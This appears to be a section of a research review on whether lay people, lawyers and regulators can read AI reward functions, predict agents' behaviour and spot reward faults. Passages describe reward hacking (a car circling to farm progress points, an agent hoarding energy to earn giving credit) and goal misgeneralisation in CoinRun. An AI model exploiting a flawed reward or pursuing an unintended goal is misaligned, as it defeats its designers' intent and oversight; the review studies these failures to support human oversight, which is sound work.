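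The students' verdicts matched grounded semantics, the rule AJAR uses, 75% of the time. That is well above the 33% expected from guessing, but below the 80% a student would have scored by marking every argument "undecided", because grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Cramer and Guillaume noticed that many students had a simple strategy of choosing "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt. They set aside 12 students whose answers often contradicted each other, such as accepting both an argument and its attacker. Of the other 49, 22 gave answers that fitted the simple strategy. The remaining 27 seem to have worked harder, and CF2 predicted their verdicts better than grounded semantics did (79.75% to 73.09%).

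The people who think hardest about a graph with loops may therefore be the most likely to disagree with AJAR about it. Cautious residents who mark a pro "undecided" might expect it to count for half, but AJAR's formulas count only accepted arguments, so it counts for nothing. Alcaraz recommends a different convention for graphs with mutual attacks because of how the agents behave, and these results are a second reason to consider one. Designers could also avoid loops, since all of these rules produce the same result for a graph without any.

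### The words in the nodes

Formal argumentation evaluates arguments only by the arrows between them, regardless of their content. Cramer and Guillaume write that most people can't properly understand the task in this abstract form, with letters in place of arguments. They didn't test this claim, but cite a 1993 book on the psychology of reasoning. Because of this concern, they gave the students arguments about islanders and treasure. A regulator who received an argument graph with code names in the nodes would face the abstract version of the task.

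However, when arguments are put into words, people's opinions affect how they judge them. Hunter and colleagues describe earlier findings about two stories with equivalent formal structures. In one, a newspaper casts doubt on a usually accurate weather forecaster, and in the other, a friend casts doubt on a mechanic who is advising on a used car. People judged the two differently, apparently because of what they knew about forecasts and cars. Petrović and colleagues found a similar effect with the exchange about water, which was meant to trigger a preference for natural things. It lowered by 71% the odds that people would rate the unattacked argument as the strongest.

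When predicting a reward, a resident who thinks it is prudent to store energy for later may refuse to accept that "hoarded energy earlier" defeats anything, and so get the reward wrong. The same refusal can help the resident contest the reward, because it identifies a particular arrow and a reason for removing it. A developer who tests a graph on users should therefore ask them separately what the system will accept and what they think it should accept.

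### Do the drawing and a tutorial help?

Vesic and colleagues gave 57 of their students both text and graphs, and the other 41 only the text. Both groups had the same tutorial. They rated arguments in 16 tasks, and the researchers checked the ratings against five principles from argumentation theory. The figures are average compliance:

| What the principle requires | Text only | Text and graph |
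|---|---|---|
| Unrelated new arguments don't change the ranking of the old ones | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Two sets of arguments with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| An unattacked argument rates higher than an attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| An unattacked argument gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

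The group with graphs did better on all 44 items, and significantly better on 27. The largest gain was in recognising the same pattern of attacks when the wording differed, which would be useful to a lawyer comparing how a system treats two households. Vesic and colleagues acknowledge that the last principle is a doubtful test of understanding, because a person can disagree with an argument that nobody in the text has attacked.

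Petrović and colleagues also expected their graph to help, but it made no significant difference, either for reinstatement or for rating the unattacked argument highest. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on the latter, which is the fourth principle in the table. One likely reason is training. The students in Belgrade had a tutorial and control questions before they saw any task, while the online participants went straight to the arguments and finished the whole questionnaire in 100 seconds on average. Petrović and colleagues conclude that people may need instruction to benefit from a graph. But the experiments also differed in their participants, texts and rating scales, and a technical error left Petrović and colleagues with groups of unequal size, from 116 to 400 people.

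*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* gives more direct evidence on training. A short tutorial significantly improved people's performance on several principles. Graphs again helped with the basic principles, but not with reinstatement. People given only text also did better if they had already worked on graphical tasks, especially if they had drawn the graph themselves. So Chaput's web app for building argument graphs, which he made for designing rewards, could also be a good way to teach people to read such graphs.

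Graphs may help some readers more than others. In both papers, people who did well on trick questions that tempt them into a quick wrong answer benefited more from the graphs. Someone who glances at a published graph is likely to gain less than someone who studies it.

### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency, and researchers have proposed them for medicine and for weighing legal evidence. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues asked 20 people from different professions about a network for a homicide case. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks, nine had heard of them, and three said they had basic knowledge. Participants saw the network and four explanations of it: a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, a table with levels, and generated sentences.

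The network itself and the scenarios were the easiest to understand, with 11 votes. Eleven people said the network gave the most insight. The table did worst, and 13 people couldn't draw any conclusion from it. Four people called the generated sentences the easiest to understand, while eight called them the most confusing. Six complained that the language was unnatural.

Participants often said that parts of the material were unexplained. They cited the percentages nine times, the meaning of the arrows and the way the pictures were produced seven times, and the colours six times. Butz and colleagues conclude that anyone offering such an explanation should state what a reader needs to know beforehand.

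The survey measured how well people thought they understood, and had no correct answers to check theirs against. Many of those who voted for the network could therefore have misread it. In the two-node example above, a juror who thinks the testimony makes it 80% likely that the defendant was present would probably call the diagram clear, even though that estimate is 33 percentage points too high. The researchers also note that the case came from earlier work on the scenario method, which may have favoured that method.

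People talked in terms of scenarios 13 times, and not only when discussing the scenario method. A developer could explain an argument graph with a scenario that follows one household through one evening and shows which arguments apply at each step.

### How much of a glimpse?

An untrained reader can learn from an argument graph which considerations the designers included, because the labels are in ordinary language. In the neighbourhood example, a resident would see that hoarding matters and that a shortage can be an excuse. A plain list of the same labels would provide most of this information. The graph adds arrows, which people can't be relied on to interpret without instruction.

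A tutorial with a few examples seems to be enough for most people to match simple arguments to the right arrows and to see that an unattacked argument is in a stronger position than an attacked one. It probably isn't enough for them to work out a chain of defences or a loop the way AJAR does. Lawyers might find this easier because they deal with exceptions to exceptions all the time, but the participants in these experiments were mostly students, online workers and passers-by.

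Software could do the hardest part for them, which is working out which arguments are accepted. AJAR's judges already record this at each step, so a developer could show the graph for a particular evening with accepted arguments in one colour and defeated ones in another. The resident would then only have to check whether each condition was true and whether each attack was fair.

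## Can people predict an AI system's behaviour from its reward function?

A resident who understands every line of a reward function still has to work out what an agent trained on it will do. Someone reading a reward for generosity would have to think two steps ahead to foresee the hoarding that Chaput describes. Two rewards that look nothing alike may also favour exactly the same behaviour. Even a reader who works out perfectly what a reward favours can mispredict the agent, because a trained agent may not do what its reward favours.

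### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Suppose an agent can travel from A to B and from B to a goal. The first step pays 0 and the second pays 10. A designer who wants to encourage the agent along the way can use potential shaping, which changes the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the old reward and R′ the new one. The agent leaves situation s and enters s′. The potential, Φ, gives each situation a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, Φ(B) = 8 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, the rewards are:

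| Step | Old reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 8 − 0 | 8 |
| B to the goal | 10 | 0 − 8 | 2 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 − 8 | −8 |

The whole route gives a total reward of 10 under both versions. But a lay reader who saw 8 for reaching B and 2 for reaching the goal would probably think B was the aim. The reader might also worry that the agent would move back and forth between A and B to collect the 8 repeatedly. The last row rules this out by subtracting 8 for going back.

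Shaping adds a situation's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The potentials along a route therefore cancel except at its two ends, so the total reward for every route from A to the goal changes by the same amount (here, zero) and the best route stays the best. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that this holds however the environment works. In tasks that end, the final situations must have a potential of zero. Otherwise a designer could add 5 to one ending and nothing to another, and that might change which ending is worth reaching.

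Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does replacing a guaranteed reward of 5 with a coin toss between 0 and 10, because the system is trained to get the highest average reward. A resident might well object to the coin toss as a gamble. Unlike shaping, this swap preserves the best behaviour only while the odds stay the same.

Shaping can also enter a reward unintentionally. Jenner and Gleave note that people who give feedback tend to reward progress towards a goal, so a reward learned from their choices may contain some shaping.

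### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave use this freedom to make rewards easier to read. Their program searches for the potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward, and shows that version to the reader. They measure simplicity in two ways:

- **Sparsity** favours rewards that are close to zero on average, so that the reader only has to look at the few that aren't. Over the three steps in the table, the average size is 3.3 for the old reward and 6 for the new one, so the program would prefer the old one.
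- **Smoothness** favours small differences between one reward and the next, so that the reader can follow a trend. On the direct route to the goal, the smoothest choice is Φ(B) = 5, which pays 5 for each step.

They suggest showing the reader the best version on each measure. In the example, one version would give reward only for reaching the goal, and the other would give it steadily for progress. Both are correct, and a reader who saw them together would be less likely to mistake B for the aim.

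This approach produces a simplified reward that favours the same behaviour as the original, which is an advantage over fitting a simpler model to the reward or describing it in a rubric, as ARGO does.

The method worked well on rewards that the researchers had disguised. They took a 10-by-10 grid where one square gives a reward of 1, and added three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also recovered a more complicated reward for following a diagonal path.

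Simplification did much less for rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations in the same grids. Simplifying the reward learned from comparisons tended to make the goal square stand out more, but Jenner and Gleave didn't find either version easy to understand. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but remained noisy. The researchers think most of this noise comes from real errors in the learned rewards, because the program produced clean results when they shaped the true reward. They judged all the plots themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a non-specialist would find the simplified rewards any clearer.

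Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but shaping can make that policy easier or harder to learn. In a large maze, an agent that explores at random might never find a single distant reward of 10, while one that earns rewards for making progress might find it quickly. A reader shown the simplified reward could therefore correctly work out the best behaviour but wrongly predict what the agent does, because the agent may not have learned that behaviour.

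### When the agent learns a different goal

An agent can also learn a goal its reward doesn't favour, even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent does well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, which comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so nothing distinguished getting the coin from getting to the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it and carried on to the end.

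Someone who read this reward would have predicted that the agent would go for the coin. Reading more carefully wouldn't have corrected the prediction, because the reward contained no mistake. Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree, by contrast, had a gap that a reader could in principle have noticed.

CoinRun is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but not of how often it happens in larger systems. The experiment used small agents in a simple game, and varying the coin's position in some of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The result is still a reason for regulators to ask about the training situations as well as the reward. For example, if shortages in the simulated neighbourhood only happened in the evening, an agent rewarded for helping neighbours in need might learn to give energy away every evening, and might do nothing about a shortage at noon.

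### Predicting an agent's next move

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed test of whether people outside AI can predict an agent's behaviour. The researchers recruited 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

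The researchers gave some of the students reward bars, which split Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of its future reward, into types:

Q(s, a) = sum over reward types c of Q_c(s, a)

In a made-up example, an agent can attack a big fort or a small one. The big fort has a bar of +90 for damage to enemies and one of −40 for later damage to friends, a total of 50. The small fort has bars of +60 and −5, a total of 55. The agent attacks the small fort, and the bars show that the risk to friends decided the choice. These bars are forecasts that the agent has learned, whereas the reward function only scores what has just happened.

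One group saw the reward bars, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. All four groups saw the agent's moves and score.

At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the control group. Students who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than those who hadn't. Of the 46 students who said that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

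The bars also revealed a fault that nobody could have found by reading the game's scoring rules. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its friends, and its estimates included the resulting losses. The random attacks stopped after training, but its estimates still included heavy losses from them. Eight students noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

These better descriptions didn't clearly lead to better predictions. With four objects to choose from, a student who guessed would be right 25% of the time:

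- In two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.
- When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, 77% of students wrongly predicted the agent's choice. Many expected it to attack the tank, but it attacked something else. About two thirds of those who got this right had seen the bars.
- In three decisions, students with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. One control student correctly predicted an attack simply because the target had the lowest health of all the enemies.
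- In four decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right without any explanation.

Students didn't get better as the session went on. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, examines how students justified their predictions. Those with bars often tried to imagine what the next bars would look like. Students who had only the bars referred less to the current state of the game than the other groups. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

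More information also took more effort to use. Students who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They also reported more time pressure than expected from adding the separate effects of the bars and the maps.

The experiment may underestimate how much a readable reward function helps people predict behaviour. Students saw the bars for a decision only after they had predicted it, so they had to rely on memory of earlier decisions. A regulator with a copy of the reward function could consult it for every new case. On the other hand, members of the public would probably have found the task harder. About half the participants were engineering students, 78% had played at least ten hours of similar games, and everyone began with a 20-minute tutorial.

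### Listing the weights or showing the behaviour

Another way to explain a reward function is to show the behaviour it leads to. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) compares this with listing the features and their weights, for rewards that are weighted sums. Sanneman and Shah warn that a person may understand every weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They expected lists to work better for simple rewards, and examples such as the agent's best and worst routes for complicated ones.

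Their later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), seems to go against that expectation. Giving people the reward directly worked well however many features it had, and abstraction, which groups features into broader concepts, came next. People still understood less and found the task more demanding as the number of features grew. Seeing all or nearly all of the reward also took more effort, while abstractions reduced the effort and got better ratings when rewards were complicated. This is encouraging for advocates of readable rewards, but reading the reward directly becomes tiring when it is complicated enough to need checking.

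Knowing a reward function's weights is also a different skill from knowing what behaviour they favour. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports an experiment on how to measure agreement between a person's idea of a reward and the agent's. The measures fell into two groups, one for features and weights and the other for behaviour. A developer who finds that users can rank the criteria in a rubric therefore can't assume that those users know what the system will do.

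Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested both skills on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Most of them were presumably from outside AI, although the researchers don't describe selecting for that. Fifty-one people worked with a 5-by-5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. They saw a simplified map that merged the squares into one to eight coloured regions, then ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would earn the most. The researchers scored the path as

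score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

If the best path earns 4, the worst earns −1 and the person's path earns 3, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

The researchers varied how much the simplified map distorted the true rewards. For example, if a map merges a square worth 0.2 with one worth 0.6, the reader's best guess for both is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.2 each time. The researchers tested people on two grids, one where rewards fell steadily with distance from a single square and one where they were random. On both, people did worse with more distorted maps. The correlation between distortion and the accuracy of people's rankings was −0.97 on the steady grid and −0.83 on the random one. For the paths, it was −0.63 and −0.68.

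Another 47 people did a version where the reward depended on colour. They saw which colours were valuable, then planned a path across a grid of coloured samples. Less distorted explanations still led to better rankings, but no longer to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the more complicated pictures caused this. In the first version, people could draw a path directly on the map of rewards, while here they had to look up the value of each colour first. Most real rewards are more like the colour version, because criteria such as fairness or affordability aren't already marked on a map of possible actions.

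In these tests, the right answer was the best path under the stated reward, whereas the students in the strategy game had to predict what a trained agent would do, including any quirks it had picked up in training. People may therefore be good at working out what a reward favours but bad at predicting how a system trained on it will behave.

The CoinRun case suggests a reason to show weights and behaviour together. A list of weights would lead people to expect the agent to go for the coin, and so would a video of a training level. A video of a level with the coin moved, shown next to the weights, would reveal the mismatch. Anderson and colleagues came fairly close to this. Their students saw the agent's moves along with the bars, although the bars showed forecasts instead of the reward itself. A doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to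 Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), focuses on using demonstrations to teach people an agent's reward function.

### Comparing what happened with what might have happened

Counterfactual explanations show how a score would have changed if the agent had done something else. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) applies this idea to learned rewards. Each explanation compares two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same situation and gives the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets +4, and one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2.

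A household could understand such a pair without reading any rules. For example, it might learn that its agent got 0.5 for buying power from the national grid last night and would have got 1 for using the battery. But a single pair often has several possible explanations. The car's lower reward could be a penalty for swerving, for being near the other lane, or for both, and the user would need more pairs to find out which.

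Wehner and colleagues therefore had a program choose the pairs. It looks for short, realistic alternatives that start at important moments, differ greatly in reward but little in behaviour, and don't repeat earlier examples. They tried it on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent has to rescue people and reduce the fire.

Wehner and colleagues evaluated the explanations with a neural network instead of human readers. The network learned from 800 pairs, which the researchers had converted into 46 measurements, and then predicted the rewards for behaviour it hadn't seen. It learned much more from pairs produced by the best search method than from randomly generated ones, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60. The researchers say their results don't prove that the explanations would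 inform people.

A person could score lower than the network, because few residents would read 800 examples and people can keep track of only a few features at once. But people also know what a fire is, so they might need far fewer examples and could score higher. The length of an explanation made little difference to the network, though the researchers warn against assuming the same for humans. The test also covered only rewards, and someone who could predict every reward would still have to work out what an agent trained on them would do.

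### From small games to chatbots

None of these experiments with people used a language model's reward function, so the results apply only partly to language models. Sanneman and colleagues mention chatbot training as one reason to study how people understand rewards, but their participants read maps of grids and colours.

Gaebler and colleagues' rubric is a weighted sum, like the rewards that Sanneman and Shah studied. If people understand less as the number of features grows, they will probably struggle with the rubric's 89 active items. The students were often wrong about the agent in the strategy game, even though it had only four possible attacks. A chatbot can produce almost any text, so people can't go through its options one by one. Readers would also have to foresee side effects, such as the harmfulness that came with higher weights on helpfulness.

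A language model, rather than a person, read ARGO's rubric and used it to predict the reward model's choices. The agreement between the rubric and the reward model therefore doesn't show that people could predict how a chatbot would behave after training on that reward.

A test with people wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could show participants a rubric, a prompt and two answers, one from a chatbot before training on the rubric and one from after, and ask which came from the trained version. Some prompts should differ from those used in training. Otherwise, a chatbot could appear to have learned what the rubric rewards when it had learned something else, as an agent could on the original CoinRun levels.

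## Can readers find the faults in a reward function?

A reader who can't foresee everything a system will do may still notice that its reward function rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away. A car that completes a 1,000-metre trip earns 1,000 points. A car that drives in a small circle, 10 metres towards the destination and 10 metres back, earns 10 points per lap. After 101 laps it has more points than the car that arrived, and it can keep earning them without ever arriving.

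This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) also illustrate it with a circling car in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, but they dislike the term because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly pursuing a flawed formula. In another case, Chaput's agent hoarded energy so that it could earn credit for giving it away. To object before training starts, a reader has to find the loop in the specification, where the only clue is a missing deduction.

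### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks for reward functions and tried them on 19 papers about self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for results | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
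| 2. Order of preference | The formula ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 formulas |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The formula accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 formulas |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained car does something bad that the reward encourages | No disasters, one mild case |
| 5. Missing terms | The formula ignores a result that people care about | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
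| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards the researchers studied in detail came with such a guarantee. One formula penalised every change of lane, which would discourage a car from moving over to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. The mild loophole in the fourth row came from a racing game. The reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, and the designers acknowledged that the car therefore didn't take the best line.

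### A crash or a parked car

The second check takes two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and works out which one the formula prefers. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. This is the calculation for the formula published with CARLA, a driving simulator, on a route of 1 kilometre:

| Term | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
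|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × metres of progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −0.00002 × damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car in the opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

The formula scores the crash 501 points higher than the alternative. It deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It deducts 100,000 times as much for crossing into the other lane.

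Arriving safely still earns the most, so a car that has learned to drive well would earn less by crashing. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't drive safely, such as in thick fog, because the formula then favours setting off anyway. One of the seven formulas that failed was for the racing game, and the researchers say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

### How much risk the formula accepts

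Two formulas ranked the parked car above the crash. The third check asks how often a car could crash before the formula would prefer to leave it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

score for staying parked = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

One of the two formulas, for crossing an intersection, gives a car 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per time step. Under the researchers' assumptions about timing, staying put scores −1, crossing scores 0.8 and crashing scores −10.1. Trying to cross and staying put therefore have the same average score when p, the chance of crossing safely, is about 0.83. This means a car that crashes on nearly one crossing in six can still score higher on average than a car that waits.

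The other formula was the strictest of the nine, and it breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. (Their appendix gives −515.71 as this formula's score for a crash. The formula actually comes to about −2,342, and only that figure leads to their answer of 1.02 kilometres. A reader with a calculator could find this slip too.)

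The same arithmetic shows that the CARLA formula's crash penalty is far too small. A car that crashes once every 2,000 kilometres earns about 2 million points between crashes, so the penalty would have to exceed about 2 million points before leaving that car parked scored higher than driving it.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low early in training. A car that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A regulator who finds a small penalty should therefore ask which stage of training it comes from.

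### Which checks could a lawyer run?

The crash and risk checks need only multiplication and one equation, but the numbers are harder to get. The weight of −0.00002 means little until a reader knows that damage runs from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues also needed route lengths, speeds and time limits, and had to assume some of them. Of the ten papers they studied closely, only one fully described its task, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors. A lawyer should first ask for the units and range of every term.

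Looking for missing terms takes no arithmetic, and lawyers may be better at it than engineers. The researchers list several things a driving reward might need to cover, including obeying the law, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The CARLA formula has no term for traffic lights, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything loses no reward. Double counting is also fairly easy to spot. For example, a formula that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice.

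A passenger could find a fault in a reward formula that looks fair. Suppose a taxi earns a reward equal to the share of the route it completes. A service that always drops people off halfway would average 0.5 per trip, and so would one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, so they conclude that the formula needs more thought.

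Disputes about weights might be easier if every term were in money. The researchers suggest using money because designers could then add the terms without choosing weights, and because governments already put a price on some of the outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If getting across the intersection is worth $5 to a passenger, the intersection formula values avoiding a collision at $50. The formula's "−10" might have looked severe, but a lawyer could easily attack the $50 figure.

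The remaining checks need more than the formula. Deciding whether shaping is safe takes some theory. The finished reward doesn't show whether it was designed by trial and error, so a lawyer would have to ask for design records. Loopholes tend to appear during training, but once somebody suspects one, they can test it with arithmetic by scoring the same drive with and without the suspicious behaviour and seeing which version scores higher.

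Knox and colleagues, who are specialists, ran the checks themselves and showed that serious faults can be found in published formulas. Their results don't show whether a lawyer would find these faults without the list of checks, or would think to compare a crash with a parked car.

A neural reward model can also score the two drives, so that comparison doesn't require a readable reward. The researchers say their checks could partly evaluate learned rewards. Reading a reward helps a person think of useful comparisons. Someone who sees that the ARGO rubric rewarded a confident tone could compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one. Someone who sees that the tree has no clear boundary for the cart's position could test it by starting the cart at the edge of the track.

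A fault in the reward may also be harmless. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the points in Seaquest, an Atari game, and found that it relied mostly on the score display. When they removed the display, the network's rewards became much noisier, yet an agent trained on these rewards played about as well as one trained on the true reward. A developer could answer an objection with a result like this, and the objector would then have to find a situation where the fault changes what the system does.

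### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Researchers found all the faults above by looking for them, but people busy working through cases may do worse when they can see how a model works. The main evidence concerns a model that predicts apartment prices, not a reward function. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States, with hypotheses registered in advance.

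The simpler of their two models priced apartments in Manhattan like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment sold for. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only the apartment's features and the model's price. One of the two models used eight features, and both gave nearly the same prices.

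The last apartment they saw was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The simple model prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because neither model accounts for whether the number of bathrooms makes sense for the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's prices for ordinary apartments, by about 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the reported test statistics. But on the odd apartment, people who could see the weights of either model corrected its price by about $37,000 less than people who couldn't. The next table gives this shortfall for each experiment in standard deviations, calculated the same way. The number of people excludes those who saw no model and those who were told that the prices came from a human expert.

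| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Loss from seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | – | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

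The loss is small to moderate and appeared in three of the four experiments. It also depends on the case. In the first two experiments, seeing the weights didn't significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, but it did leave their estimates further from the actual selling price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes, information overload and anchoring. The numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who could see the weights may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's price. They correctly guessed that it would be high, and that guess was in front of them when they estimated the real price. In the third experiment, they saw their own earlier estimate instead, and the loss disappeared.

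In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, yet the loss came back, and the warning then removed it. This supports overload as at least part of the explanation. But two weights and a subtraction aren't much information, so another reason may be that people are less inclined to question a result when they can follow the sum. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, but the second experiment found no significant difference.

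In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's estimates, and they made the largest errors in their own estimates for ordinary apartments.

The experiments are weaker evidence about audits. Participants judged one apartment after another, and nobody asked them whether the model was reasonable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered that question when they designed the test. They saw from the weights that each extra bathroom added $350,000 whatever the rest of the apartment was like, and invented the apartment with three bathrooms to exploit this. They say this would have been harder if they couldn't see the weights. A regulator who reviews a specification before release is in much the same position as the researchers, while a resident who checks last night's score is closer to the participants. It would be useful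 to show non-specialists the weights and ask them to describe an apartment that the model would misprice.

The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgment first, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. An energy company could do the same with residents' scores. It could ask a household whether anything unusual had happened that evening and what score would be fair before showing which arguments counted.

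### Telling people where to look

Faults may be easier to find in a model of one's own opinions, because the reader knows what it ought to contain. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people affected by a food-donation service build models of their own views on who should receive the food. The models then voted on their behalf to settle the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. According to a summary of *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. That is encouraging for participation, but people can feel confident in a model and still have missed a fault in it. People reading a company's reward function also have no such personal standard to compare it with.

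*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured whether people's corrections improved a reward function. In the study, people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it by hand. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies a lot, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. The method identifies features that vary like this and asks for new demonstrations that address them.

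Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions of the request. The researchers told them all four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. In each version, they gave three demonstrations for each of two gaps in the reward, one about the laptop and one about people. The last column shows the average change in how good the robot's preferred movements were, as a share of the range from worst to best.

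| What people got before demonstrating | Change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot carrying the mug as it had learned to | −0.016 |
| A sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature therefore beat watching the robot by 0.037, or nearly 4% of the range. Most of this gain seems to come from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. When people were told which feature to work on, the algorithm treated their new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this adjustment, the result in the third row fell to −0.017, about the same as the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant.

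The participants' own reports are more relevant to finding faults. After watching the robot, they often misidentified the feature it had neglected, although they knew all four goals. After reading the explanation, nearly all of them said they had focused on the right feature. Even so, as many people preferred watching the robot as preferred the explanation (five each), and two preferred no guidance. Participants also didn't find the explanation significantly less work.

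The explanation was always correct because the researchers had chosen the gap themselves. A developer who points regulators to a suspected fault could be wrong, or could have a motive to highlight a minor one. Merker and colleagues also found that when the robot named one feature, people's demonstrations became less consistent on the others, as if they were paying less attention to them. A regulator given a list of known problems might likewise check the rest of the reward function less carefully.

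## Does the published document match what steers the model?

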